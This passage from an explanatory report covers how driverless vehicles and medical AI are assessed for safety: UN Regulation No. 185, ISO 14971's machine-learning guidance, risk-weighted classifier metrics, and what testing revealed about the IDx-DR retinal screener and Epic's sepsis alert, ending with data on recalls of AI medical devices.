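The component estimates could still strengthen the evidence from a fleet. Dong and colleagues suggest using them as the starting point for a statistical assessment of the whole vehicle, which would then be updated with data from road miles, so that those miles are not the only evidence. A starting estimate that is ten times too optimistic would make the final estimate too optimistic as well, so engineers would first need to check the component estimates against ordinary tests.

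### UN Regulation No. 185

Regulators have chosen to examine the company's argument instead of setting a mileage target. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members include Japan, China and the United States.

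UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. The vehicles it covers include cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (UNECE, 2026). A parallel global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring after sale. The safety case must show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the draft global regulation, authorities judge whether the evidence, including simulations, is suitable and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. UL 4600 takes a similar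 approach, but under the drafts a public authority can refuse approval.

The draft monitoring rules require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities, and vehicles to record data about the system's performance (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). If an occurrence contradicts a claim in the safety case, the report can serve the same purpose as a safety performance indicator. How well this works depends on what counts as critical, and UNECE (2026) leaves the thresholds for that to a separate guidance document.

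Much of the interpretation of the UN rules is still unsettled. A working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes the safety case, monitoring and end-to-end systems, in which one network does most of the driving. The motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

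### US federal rules

The global technical regulation does not bind US manufacturers unless the federal government turns it into a domestic rule. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the US representative announced plans to publish the draft for public comment, according to UNECE. In October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, sent the UN working group a paper listing possible chapters. These include a safety case and continuous safety monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but they are topics for future work and place no duties on companies.

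NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes since 2021. Since June 2025 it has required fewer reports of minor damage, which brings its reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers. The order has no equivalent of the UN safety case, and no national rule requires companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles every month, by location and by whether a person was supervising. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, had 41 driverless crashes that met the study's criteria between 2021 and 2024, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate its crash rate without comparable mileage.

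## ISO 14971 and its machine-learning guidance: turning classifier errors into patient risk

A wrong result from a medical classifier harms a patient only through what happens next, such as a missed treatment or a needless biopsy. A robotaxi company can measure risk more directly by counting crashes, because a crash is already a harm. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to trace the steps from a wrong result to harm and estimate how likely and how serious that harm is. ISO sells the current edition, from 2019, but drafts of related guidance and several papers describe the process.

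### From a wrong result to an injury

ISO 14971 defines risk much as Guide 51 does, by the probability and severity of harm, and its process follows a similar loop. According to ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of a guide to using the standard for machine learning, the process also covers overall residual risk and monitoring whether the controls work once the product is on sale.

For the retinal classifier, the hazard is a wrong result. A hazardous situation arises when a patient who needs treatment goes home without a referral, and the harm is the resulting loss of sight. In *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, Haimerl and Reich (2025) calculate the probability of harm as p₁ × p₂, where p₁ is the probability of the wrong result and p₂ is the probability that it leads to harm.

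Suppose 5% of patients need a referral, the classifier misses 10% of them, and 4% of the missed patients lose some sight before their next screening. Then p₁ is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, p₂ is 4%, and the probability of harm is 0.5% × 4% = 0.02%, or 2 in 10,000 patients screened. Tests of the classifier help estimate p₁, but p₂ depends on how fast the disease progresses and how soon the clinic screens the patient again.

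Manufacturers often lack exact figures, so they may sort risks into levels. In an example from ISO/TR 24971, the general guide to the standard, the probability levels rise by factors of ten from "improbable" (below one in a million) to "frequent" (at least one in 1,000). The retinal risk of 2 in 10,000 would count as "probable". Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic. A risk matrix combines the two scales and marks each combination as acceptable, unacceptable or in need of further investigation.

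The manufacturer decides where those zones lie. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer's top management to define a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk. Like ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, it doesn't fix an acceptable level of risk.

If a risk is too high, the manufacturer has to reduce it. Software that rejects blurred photographs might cut the classifier's miss rate from 10% to 4%. The probability of harm would fall to 8 in 100,000, which lowers its rating by one level, to "occasional". But some patients would have to come back for a second photograph, and the manufacturer has to consider any harm from that delay. Finally, the manufacturer weighs all the remaining risks together against the benefit, such as finding disease in people who would otherwise not be screened.

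### Why software gets a failure probability of one

IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical software, uses the ISO 14971 analysis to determine how strict the development has to be. In the version amended in 2015, class A covers software that cannot lead to an unacceptable risk, class B covers software that could cause an injury that is not serious, and class C covers software that could cause death or serious injury. Manufacturers choose the class by assuming that the software fails with probability 1.

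The probability of software failure is fixed at 1 because, as with car software under ISO 26262, failures are systematic, and engineers have no agreed statistical method for predicting how often a hidden programming mistake will cause one. The software's safety class therefore depends on how serious the harm could be and whether anything outside the software would prevent it.

This assumption suits the code that attaches a photograph to the right patient's record. It is less useful for the trained model, because assuming that every result is wrong gives the same risk for a 10% miss rate as for a 1% miss rate. The manufacturer can instead estimate p₁ by measuring the miss rate in tests, provided that the test patients resemble those in the clinic. If the clinic uses a camera that the tests did not include, a pessimistic value is again easier to defend.

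### What the machine-learning guidance covers

In 2022, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published the first guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, a consensus report numbered CR34971. The FDA recognized the report. AAMI (2023) and BSI then jointly issued a revision, numbered BS/AAMI 34971 in Britain and TIR34971 in the United States.

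The guide leaves the ISO 14971 process unchanged and concentrates on what can go wrong. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) gives the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. BSI also warns that manufacturers may underestimate a risk because they lack experience with similar devices. Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, reproduces the risk categories from the 2022 report, which include:

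| Group | Listed problems | Example for the retinal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Incorrect, incomplete or subjective data; overfitting and underfitting | Specialists disagree about which photographs show disease |
| Bias | Selection bias, confounding variables, implicit bias | Most training photographs come from one hospital |
| Storage, security and privacy | Privacy failures, inability to contact a patient | The clinic cannot trace a patient after correcting a result |
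| Over-trust | Overconfidence, user workload, self-confidence | A busy nurse stops questioning the results |

"Overconfidence" here belongs to over-trust, so it concerns how far people rely on the device and not whether its scores are calibrated.

ISO has since published an international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2. According to its catalogue entry, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the first edition dates from June 2026 and excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. As a Technical Specification, it adds guidance without extending the requirements of ISO 14971. According to BSI, the risks it covers include model drift, a change in performance after release, and continuous learning, in which a device keeps updating its model with data from new patients.

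The successor contains little about uncertainty. Its final draft defines 12 terms, including bias, explainability and overfitting, but not uncertainty, confidence or calibration. ISO notes that general AI standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, but it keeps the medical definition based on probability and severity. Uncertainty about a model can therefore affect the estimated risk only through the estimate of probability. The draft devotes less than a page to risk estimation, compared with about nine pages for an annex on identifying hazards and safety characteristics.

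One useful rule in the draft is that manufacturers should set a model's performance criteria before they develop it, so that the test results cannot influence the pass mark. ISO distinguishes these criteria from those for acceptable risk. For example, a classifier could reach its target of 95% accuracy and still miss too many patients for the risk to be acceptable.

NSF, a certification and consulting organisation, reviews the published text in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) and praises a 15-row table that links hazards to harms and possible controls. It also expects manufacturers to plan when they will retrain a model and when they will return to an earlier version. But it finds that the document mentions sample size, label reliability and thresholds for detecting drift without going into detail on any of them. Manufacturers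 have to find methods for these elsewhere and justify their choices.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Haimerl and Reich propose a way to include severity when evaluating a classifier with two possible answers. They calculate:

expected risk = w_FN × P × FNR + w_FP × N × FPR

P is the number of people with the disease, and N is the number without it. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of ill people whom the classifier misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. The weights w_FN and w_FP express how bad each error is, including the probability p₂ that it leads to harm.

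To choose between models or thresholds, a developer needs only the ratio of the two kinds of risk:

c = (w_FN × P) / (w_FP × N)

The best threshold is the one with the lowest value of FPR + c × FNR. Haimerl and Reich turn this into a score from 0 to 1, called weighted balanced accuracy (WBA):

WBA = 1 − (FPR + c × FNR) / (1 + c)

A later line of the published derivation swaps the weights, so a developer who copied that line would reward a model for avoiding false alarms when misses are more harmful.

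They tested the effect of c on invented error curves for four classifiers. For the most accurate one, both error rates are 4.1% at the threshold that is best when c = 1. If c is 10, the best threshold flags about 15% of healthy people but misses only 0.8% of ill ones, which halves the expected risk compared with keeping the c = 1 threshold. If c is between 0.5 and 2, keeping that threshold raises the risk by less than 12%.

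In the paper's most striking result, using the wrong threshold increases expected risk by 196%. This result is for the least accurate classifier with c = 10, where the best threshold flags 96% of healthy people. Flagging everyone without a classifier would carry almost exactly the same risk. Developers should therefore compare each model with flagging everyone and flagging no one, because a well-chosen threshold does not make a poor test useful.

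Haimerl and Reich describe how c depends on the classifier's use. c is high for a fast-moving disease that doctors can treat only if they find it early, and lower if another test would catch the missed cases. It falls well below 1 for a slow disease if each positive result leads to a risky biopsy. They apply the same reasoning to software that inspects surgical instruments, where a missed defect matters less if the hospital checks each instrument again.

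Few researchers make this adjustment. Among 30 papers on medical classifiers from 2021 and 2022, Haimerl and Reich found only one that considered the consequences of errors when evaluating its models. They argue that manufacturers must consider these consequences, because EU law requires them to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

### When the more accurate model carries more risk

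Suppose a manufacturer tests two retinal classifiers, each on a different group of 1,000 patients, with one photograph per patient. In each group, 100 patients need a referral, the same share as in the clinics that will use the product. An expert panel decides that a missed referral is ten times as bad as a needless one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of 100 who need a referral | 20 | 8 |
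| Wrongly referred, out of 900 who do not | 27 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Expected risk per 1,000 patients | 20 × 10 + 27 = 227 | 8 × 10 + 90 = 170 |

Model A makes fewer than half as many errors, but its expected risk is a third higher. These figures are point estimates, so the next step is to replace them with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 12.7% to 29.2% | 3.5% to 15.2% |
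| Wrong referral rate | 2.0% to 4.3% | 8.1% to 12.1% |
| Expected risk, from both lower limits to both upper limits | 145 to 331 | 108 to 261 |

The ranges of risk overlap widely, but adding the limits exaggerates the overlap because both error rates are unlikely to be at their extremes together. An interval for the difference is better. Model A's risk is 57 points higher, with an approximate 95% interval from 40 points lower to 154 points higher. Because this interval includes zero, the data do not establish which model has the higher risk. They do support ranking A as more accurate, since its lead of 5.1 percentage points has an interval of 2.9 to 7.3.

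The risk score is less certain because most of it comes from only 28 missed patients across both tests, each counted ten times. If the manufacturer tested 10,000 patients per model and found the same rates, the interval for the difference would be 26 to 88 points per 1,000 patients, and B would be the safer choice.

A cheaper solution is to keep 1,000 patients per model but recruit 500 who need a referral and 500 who do not, then weight the two error rates by how common each group is in the clinic. With the same error rates, the interval would be about 7 to 107 points, just enough to rank B as safer. This works only if the 500 patients who need a referral resemble those in the clinic. If the manufacturer recruited mainly patients with advanced disease, which is easier to see, the measured miss rates would be too low.

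### Three answers instead of two

A chest X-ray can show pneumonia, tuberculosis or neither, and mistaking one disease for the other has its own consequences. *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* (Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich, 2026) extends the method to any number of classes. It weights errors by five levels of severity, from negligible (0.1) to critical (1,000), with each level weighted ten times as heavily as the one below.

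Their example is an emergency department in a developed country that X-rays patients with a suspected lung infection. From published studies they estimate that about 90% have neither disease, 10% have pneumonia and 1% have tuberculosis. They then assign a cost to each mistake:

| Actual condition | Answer: normal | Answer: pneumonia | Answer: tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 10 |
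| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Tuberculosis | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

Missing tuberculosis is critical because the disease can permanently damage the lungs and spread to other people. Mistaking tuberculosis for pneumonia is less harmful because the patient still receives treatment and follow-up. A healthy patient whom the classifier labels as having pneumonia may take unnecessary antibiotics for a while, a harm rated as minor.

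Multiplying each row by how common the condition is gives the risk from each type of error. The expected risk is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how often the model makes that error. The worst possible model would score 9 + 10 + 10 = 29, so the multiclass score is:

WBAₙ = (29 − expected risk) / 29

The researchers trained three standard image-recognition networks ten times each, on different parts of a public collection of X-rays. The last row of this table is a rule that ignores the X-ray and answers "pneumonia" for everyone, which they did not test:

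| Model | Accuracy | WBAₙ | Expected risk per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 72.7% | 0.733 | 7.7 |
| ResNeXt50 | 76.9% | 0.777 | 6.5 |
| ResNet18 | 77.3% | 0.853 | 4.3 |
| "Pneumonia" for everyone | 23% | 0.934 | 1.9 |

The risk score, WBAₙ, distinguishes the two best networks better than accuracy does. Their confidence intervals overlap for accuracy but not for WBAₙ. When the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from the test images, ResNet18 ranked first by accuracy in 72% of them and by WBAₙ in all of them. In the retinal example, accuracy was more informative because the models differed clearly in accuracy and made few high-risk errors.

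The fixed answer beats all three networks because of how the errors are weighted. If a missed pneumonia is 100 times as bad as unnecessary antibiotics, a patient with even a 1% chance of pneumonia should receive the pneumonia label. Either these networks add nothing in this emergency department, or the weighting leaves out something important, such as antibiotic resistance or the delay in reaching the right diagnosis. A score of 0.853 doesn't show this, because its zero point is the worst possible model instead of the best fixed answer. For the same reason, the score is a poor basis for comparing different medical uses, although Wiggerthale and colleagues recommend it for that.

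They also write that developers cannot adjust a threshold when a model has more than two answers. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, though, the software can do the equivalent by calculating the expected harm of each answer for the individual patient and choosing the answer with the least. It could also treat referral to a radiologist, a form of abstention, as a fourth answer with its own expected harm. The study doesn't measure calibration, and the researchers leave unfamiliar inputs and epistemic uncertainty for future work.

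The data limit what can be concluded from the error rates. All the pneumonia images come from children aged one to five at a single centre in China, while most of the tuberculosis images show adults, so a network could separate the diseases partly by recognising the patient's age. Wiggerthale and colleagues acknowledge this and present the study as a demonstration of the method. No expert panel checked the costs.

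### When the weights are uncertain too

The calculations so far treat the weights and the prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease) as known, but both are estimates, and small changes to them can reverse a ranking. In the retinal example, model B carries less risk only if a missed patient is more than 5.25 times as bad as a needless referral. Neighbouring severity levels differ by a factor of ten, so an expert panel that moved one type of error by one level could change which model the manufacturer sells.

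Prevalence matters as much. If 4% of a clinic's patients need a referral instead of 10%, the expected risk per 1,000 patients is 109 for model A and 128 for model B. The ranking reverses at a prevalence of about 5.5%. A manufacturer that sells to both specialist clinics and general screening programmes might need a different threshold for each.

Wiggerthale and colleagues tested how sensitive their ranking was to the costs by multiplying every cost by a random factor and repeating this 1,000 times. At the largest variation tested, about one cost in eight changed by more than a factor of ten, and ResNet18 still ranked first in 89.5% of cases. This is reassuring about random mistakes in the costs, but less so about a panel that consistently underrates one kind of harm, because the random factors were as likely to raise a cost as to lower it.

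In a separate test, the researchers first weighted all errors equally, then gradually increased the weight of false positives for pneumonia and reduced the weight of missed cases. ResNet18 fell from best to worst once a false positive counted about four times as much as a miss.

Plain accuracy also weights errors, because it counts every error equally and takes the prevalence from the test set, which developers often balance on purpose. Reporting it would therefore not leave the weighing entirely to doctors, as sceptics might prefer. Wiggerthale and colleagues accept that expert ratings are partly subjective, but argue that ignoring the risks for lack of precise data would be worse. Haimerl and Reich suggest common units that could make the ratings less arbitrary, such as years of healthy life lost or one-in-a-million chances of death.

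A manufacturer could more usefully report the range of weights and prevalences over which its choice of model holds. For the retinal classifiers, it could state that B is preferable if a miss is at least six times as bad as a needless referral and at least 10% of patients need one. Doctors could then judge whether those conditions fit their clinic, although the manufacturer would still need to test enough patients to support the statement. Clinic records can later correct the prevalence, but the miss rate is harder to correct because someone has to re-examine patients whom the classifier sent home.

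## Retinal screening and a sepsis alert: what testing before use showed

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a real counterpart to the invented retinal classifiers in the earlier examples. It checks photographs of the eyes for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. A primary-care clinic gets the answer within seconds, and no clinician has to interpret the images. The manufacturer, IDx, had to test the software on patients against preset limits before selling it. By contrast, Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, put a sepsis alert into hundreds of US hospitals before anyone outside the company had tested it adequately.

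### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports on 900 adults with diabetes, without symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, who enrolled at ten US primary-care clinics in the first half of 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. A professional photographer then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the software's result. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept IDx away from it until the end.

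The software had to detect retinopathy that was more than mild. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it detects, or 100% minus the miss rate. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. With input from the FDA, the researchers set two figures for each rate in advance, a floor that the trial had to rule out and a target:

| | Floor | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
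|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The software passed, but the trial is weaker evidence of its sensitivity than the result suggests. The interval rules out a true sensitivity below 75% but not one below 85%, and a system that missed 18% of patients with the disease would still fit the data. To rule out anything below 85% at the same observed rate, the trial would have needed more than 700 people with the disease. It had 198, even though the researchers had recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find more cases.

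The software missed 25 of the 198, but only one of those 25 had sight-threatening disease according to the photographs. It did worse on swelling at the centre of the retina, missing three of the 19 people in whom a separate scan of retinal thickness found it. With so few cases, the interval for its sensitivity to this swelling is wide, from 60% to 97%.

A nearly identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected sensitivity to be lower in the clinic, because novices took the photographs, the recruits were less selected, and the reference images covered more than twice as much of the retina. A clinic relying on the laboratory figure alone would have expected three misses per 100 patients with the disease instead of 13. The fairest comparison may be with ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly, whose average sensitivities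 in earlier studies were between 33% and 73% against the same grading scale.

### Patients without a result

IDx-DR can abstain from giving a result when the photographs are too poor. Before it looks for disease, separate software checks each photograph's focus, colour, exposure and field of view. If the images fail, the operator tries again up to three times, then widens the pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. Of the 852 people with a reference grading, 819 (96.1%) received a result. Nearly a quarter of them needed the drops first, so a clinic that skipped the drops would get no result for many more people.

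The remaining 33 people are missing from the published sensitivity, although ten of them had the disease. What their absence does to the estimate depends on how the clinic responds:

| How the clinic treats a rejected set of images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves these patients out, as the trial did | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Refers them all to a specialist | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
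| Sends them all home | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |

These raw counts are not statistically corrected for the deliberate recruiting. Under the product's label, clinics should retest or refer anyone without a result, according to the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. A clinic that does this makes some needless referrals but loses almost no safety. A clinic that treats "no result" as "no disease" misses ten patients in addition to the 25.

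Another 40 people had no usable reference grading, so nobody knows whether the software was right about them. Assuming the worst for all 40, Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%), which is still above the 75% minimum. (The FDA's summary divides the 73 people into 38 rejected by the software and 35 ungraded.) Nearly half of those left out had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the others, so they were not a random sample.

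The image check deals with only one source of uncertainty. It rejects a blurred photograph but cannot reject a sharp one that shows an unusual retina or a borderline case.

### One patient's result

A nurse cannot tell from a sensitivity of 87% how likely a patient's result is to be correct. In the trial, 173 of 238 positive results (73%) and 556 of 581 negative results (96%) were correct. These percentages depend on how common the disease is, as precision did for the stop-sign detector. If 10% of a clinic's patients had the disease, rather than 24% as in the trial, and the error rates stayed the same, only 48% of positive results would be correct, and 98.5% of negative results would be.

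Even a figure that is correct for the clinic is an average over its patients. IDx-DR gives no probability with its result, so a patient with a clear retina gets the same message as one who fell just short of the threshold.

Repeating the test also does not reveal which results are doubtful. In a separate study for the FDA, 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, with three operators and two cameras. For 23 of them, every usable result was the same. This is good evidence that the operator and the camera unit matter little. It also suggests that if the test misses a patient's disease, photographing the patient again the same day will probably miss it again.

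The FDA justified the residual risk by reasoning that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings give more chances to find it, and that patients should see an eye specialist every year anyway. The second reason is weak, because fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye exams. The first is better, but errors in successive years are unlikely to be independent, and a patient whose disease shows up poorly in photographs could be missed until it gets worse. The FDA's own rules for this type of device prohibit a related mistake by manufacturers, which is treating several samples from one patient as independent without justification.

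The stronger argument for accepting the risk is that the software can reach more patients. If half of patients are never examined, even perfect specialists would find only about half of the disease. Software that misses 13% of cases but reaches everyone would find 87%.

### Use since 2018

Later evidence supports the argument about access. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on training retinal software, cites the randomised ACCESS trial, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, gives the manufacturer's count of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR. The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability for the results, which the review calls exceptional. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the product, now called LumineticsCore,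 sends each result straight to the patient's electronic record.

Accuracy in everyday use is harder to establish. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also removes any continuing feedback. Specialists examine the patients the software refers and can find the false alarms, but nobody routinely checks the patients it clears. Screening programmes that keep human graders can make that check. EyeArt, a competing system, detected 95.7% of referable disease in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England. This figure isn't directly comparable with 87.2% because the patients and the reference grading were different.

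When the manufacturer updated IDx-DR in 2022, it ran the new version on images from the 2017 trial and found a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1% (Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*). Testing both versions on the same patients is an efficient way to check whether an update has broken something. But it provides no evidence about patients or clinics that have changed since 2017, and each reuse makes it easier for developers to fit the software to those images.

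The original authorisation covers only one model of camera, which is a simple and effective way to limit distribution shift. The manufacturer's next product uses a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. The manufacturer ran a new study for this camera at eight primary-care sites in 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

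### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis can kill within days, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2018, calculated a risk score every 15 minutes from a weighted sum of items in the patient's record and alerted staff if the score passed a threshold.

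Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in 2021, using its scores from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. They measured how well the model separated these stays from the rest using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

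At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). About one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. Reassessing patients at every alert would have taken 109 assessments to find each case of sepsis occurring in the next four hours (Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021)).

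Doctors had already recognised most of the cases that the model detected. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one the alert might have helped.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from what each side counted as sepsis, and when. Epic identified cases by billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by detecting a doctor's suspicion after the doctor had acted on it. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded the model's scores from after treatment had begun. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

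A second Michigan study tested this explanation using only data from before patients received tests and treatment for sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, on this data, the model did no better than chance at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. No test on the developer's own labels, however large, would have revealed this.

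Epic disputed the 2021 study, saying that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals do before use and that their low threshold suited a rapid-response team looking for many possible cases, not an attending doctor or nurse (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It also presented the 183 patients as a benefit, since clinicians might otherwise have missed them. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's better evidence was a study of 11,500 patients that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). That association may reflect other changes in care, though a low AUROC doesn't prove that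 an alert helps nobody.

The model had not gone through FDA device clearance, so its poor results show a technical problem, not a failure of that process. Each hospital decided whether to turn on the alert and which score should trigger it, often without first testing it on its own patients.

Results also varied with the setting. Across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). In two county emergency departments, the same threshold of 6 raised alerts in only 4.9% of visits (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of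 Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* considers distribution shift a possible cause, but adds that even correct alerts can overwhelm a hospital full of very sick people. A Northwell Health meta-analysis, reported by TechTarget in April 2026, puts the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It has a different kind of model, a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and training on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. To compare the four, they set each one's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The last row of the table adds back the cases that the study left out and counts them as missed:

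| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version improves on the first, which reached only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, now agree with the outside results. It did nearly as well when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

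The excluded cases matter as much here as the rejected photographs did for IDx-DR. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. This is a sensible form of abstention, but patients who already had sepsis in that hour, almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan, got no usable warning.

The thresholds show that the same score doesn't mean the same risk at every hospital. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three health systems. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss most of its sepsis cases or send its staff far too many alerts. All four systems had also tuned the model to their own records, so the study doesn't show how the model would perform without tuning.

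A model can have a good AUROC when evaluated by hospital stay and still give poor individual alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when each stay counts once, and 0.62 when each score counts separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. An evaluation by stay typically uses the patient's highest score. Sicker patients stay longer and collect more scores, so they have more chances to pass the threshold, perhaps days before sepsis begins. A nurse, however, has to respond to each alert as it arrives. In the study by Wong and colleagues, finding one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours took 21 to 35 alerts.

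By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Recalls and missing clinical evidence

The FDA reviewed IDx-DR through its De Novo route, which is for new types of device and requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. Nearly all other AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a prospective test on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examines whether devices without such evidence have more problems later.

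Of 950 AI devices checked against the FDA's recall records up to November 2024, 60 (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and 109 of those recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6).

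Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020, but not for whether the product included hardware or how many units were in use. Both could matter, since a scanner with moving parts has more ways to fail than a program, and a fault in a widely sold product is more likely to be noticed. These factors may also explain part of the result for public companies, which Lee and colleagues think could reflect investor pressure to launch quickly.

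A 2026 update suggests that hardware is indeed an important confounder. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which manufacturers had recalled 43:

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
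| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

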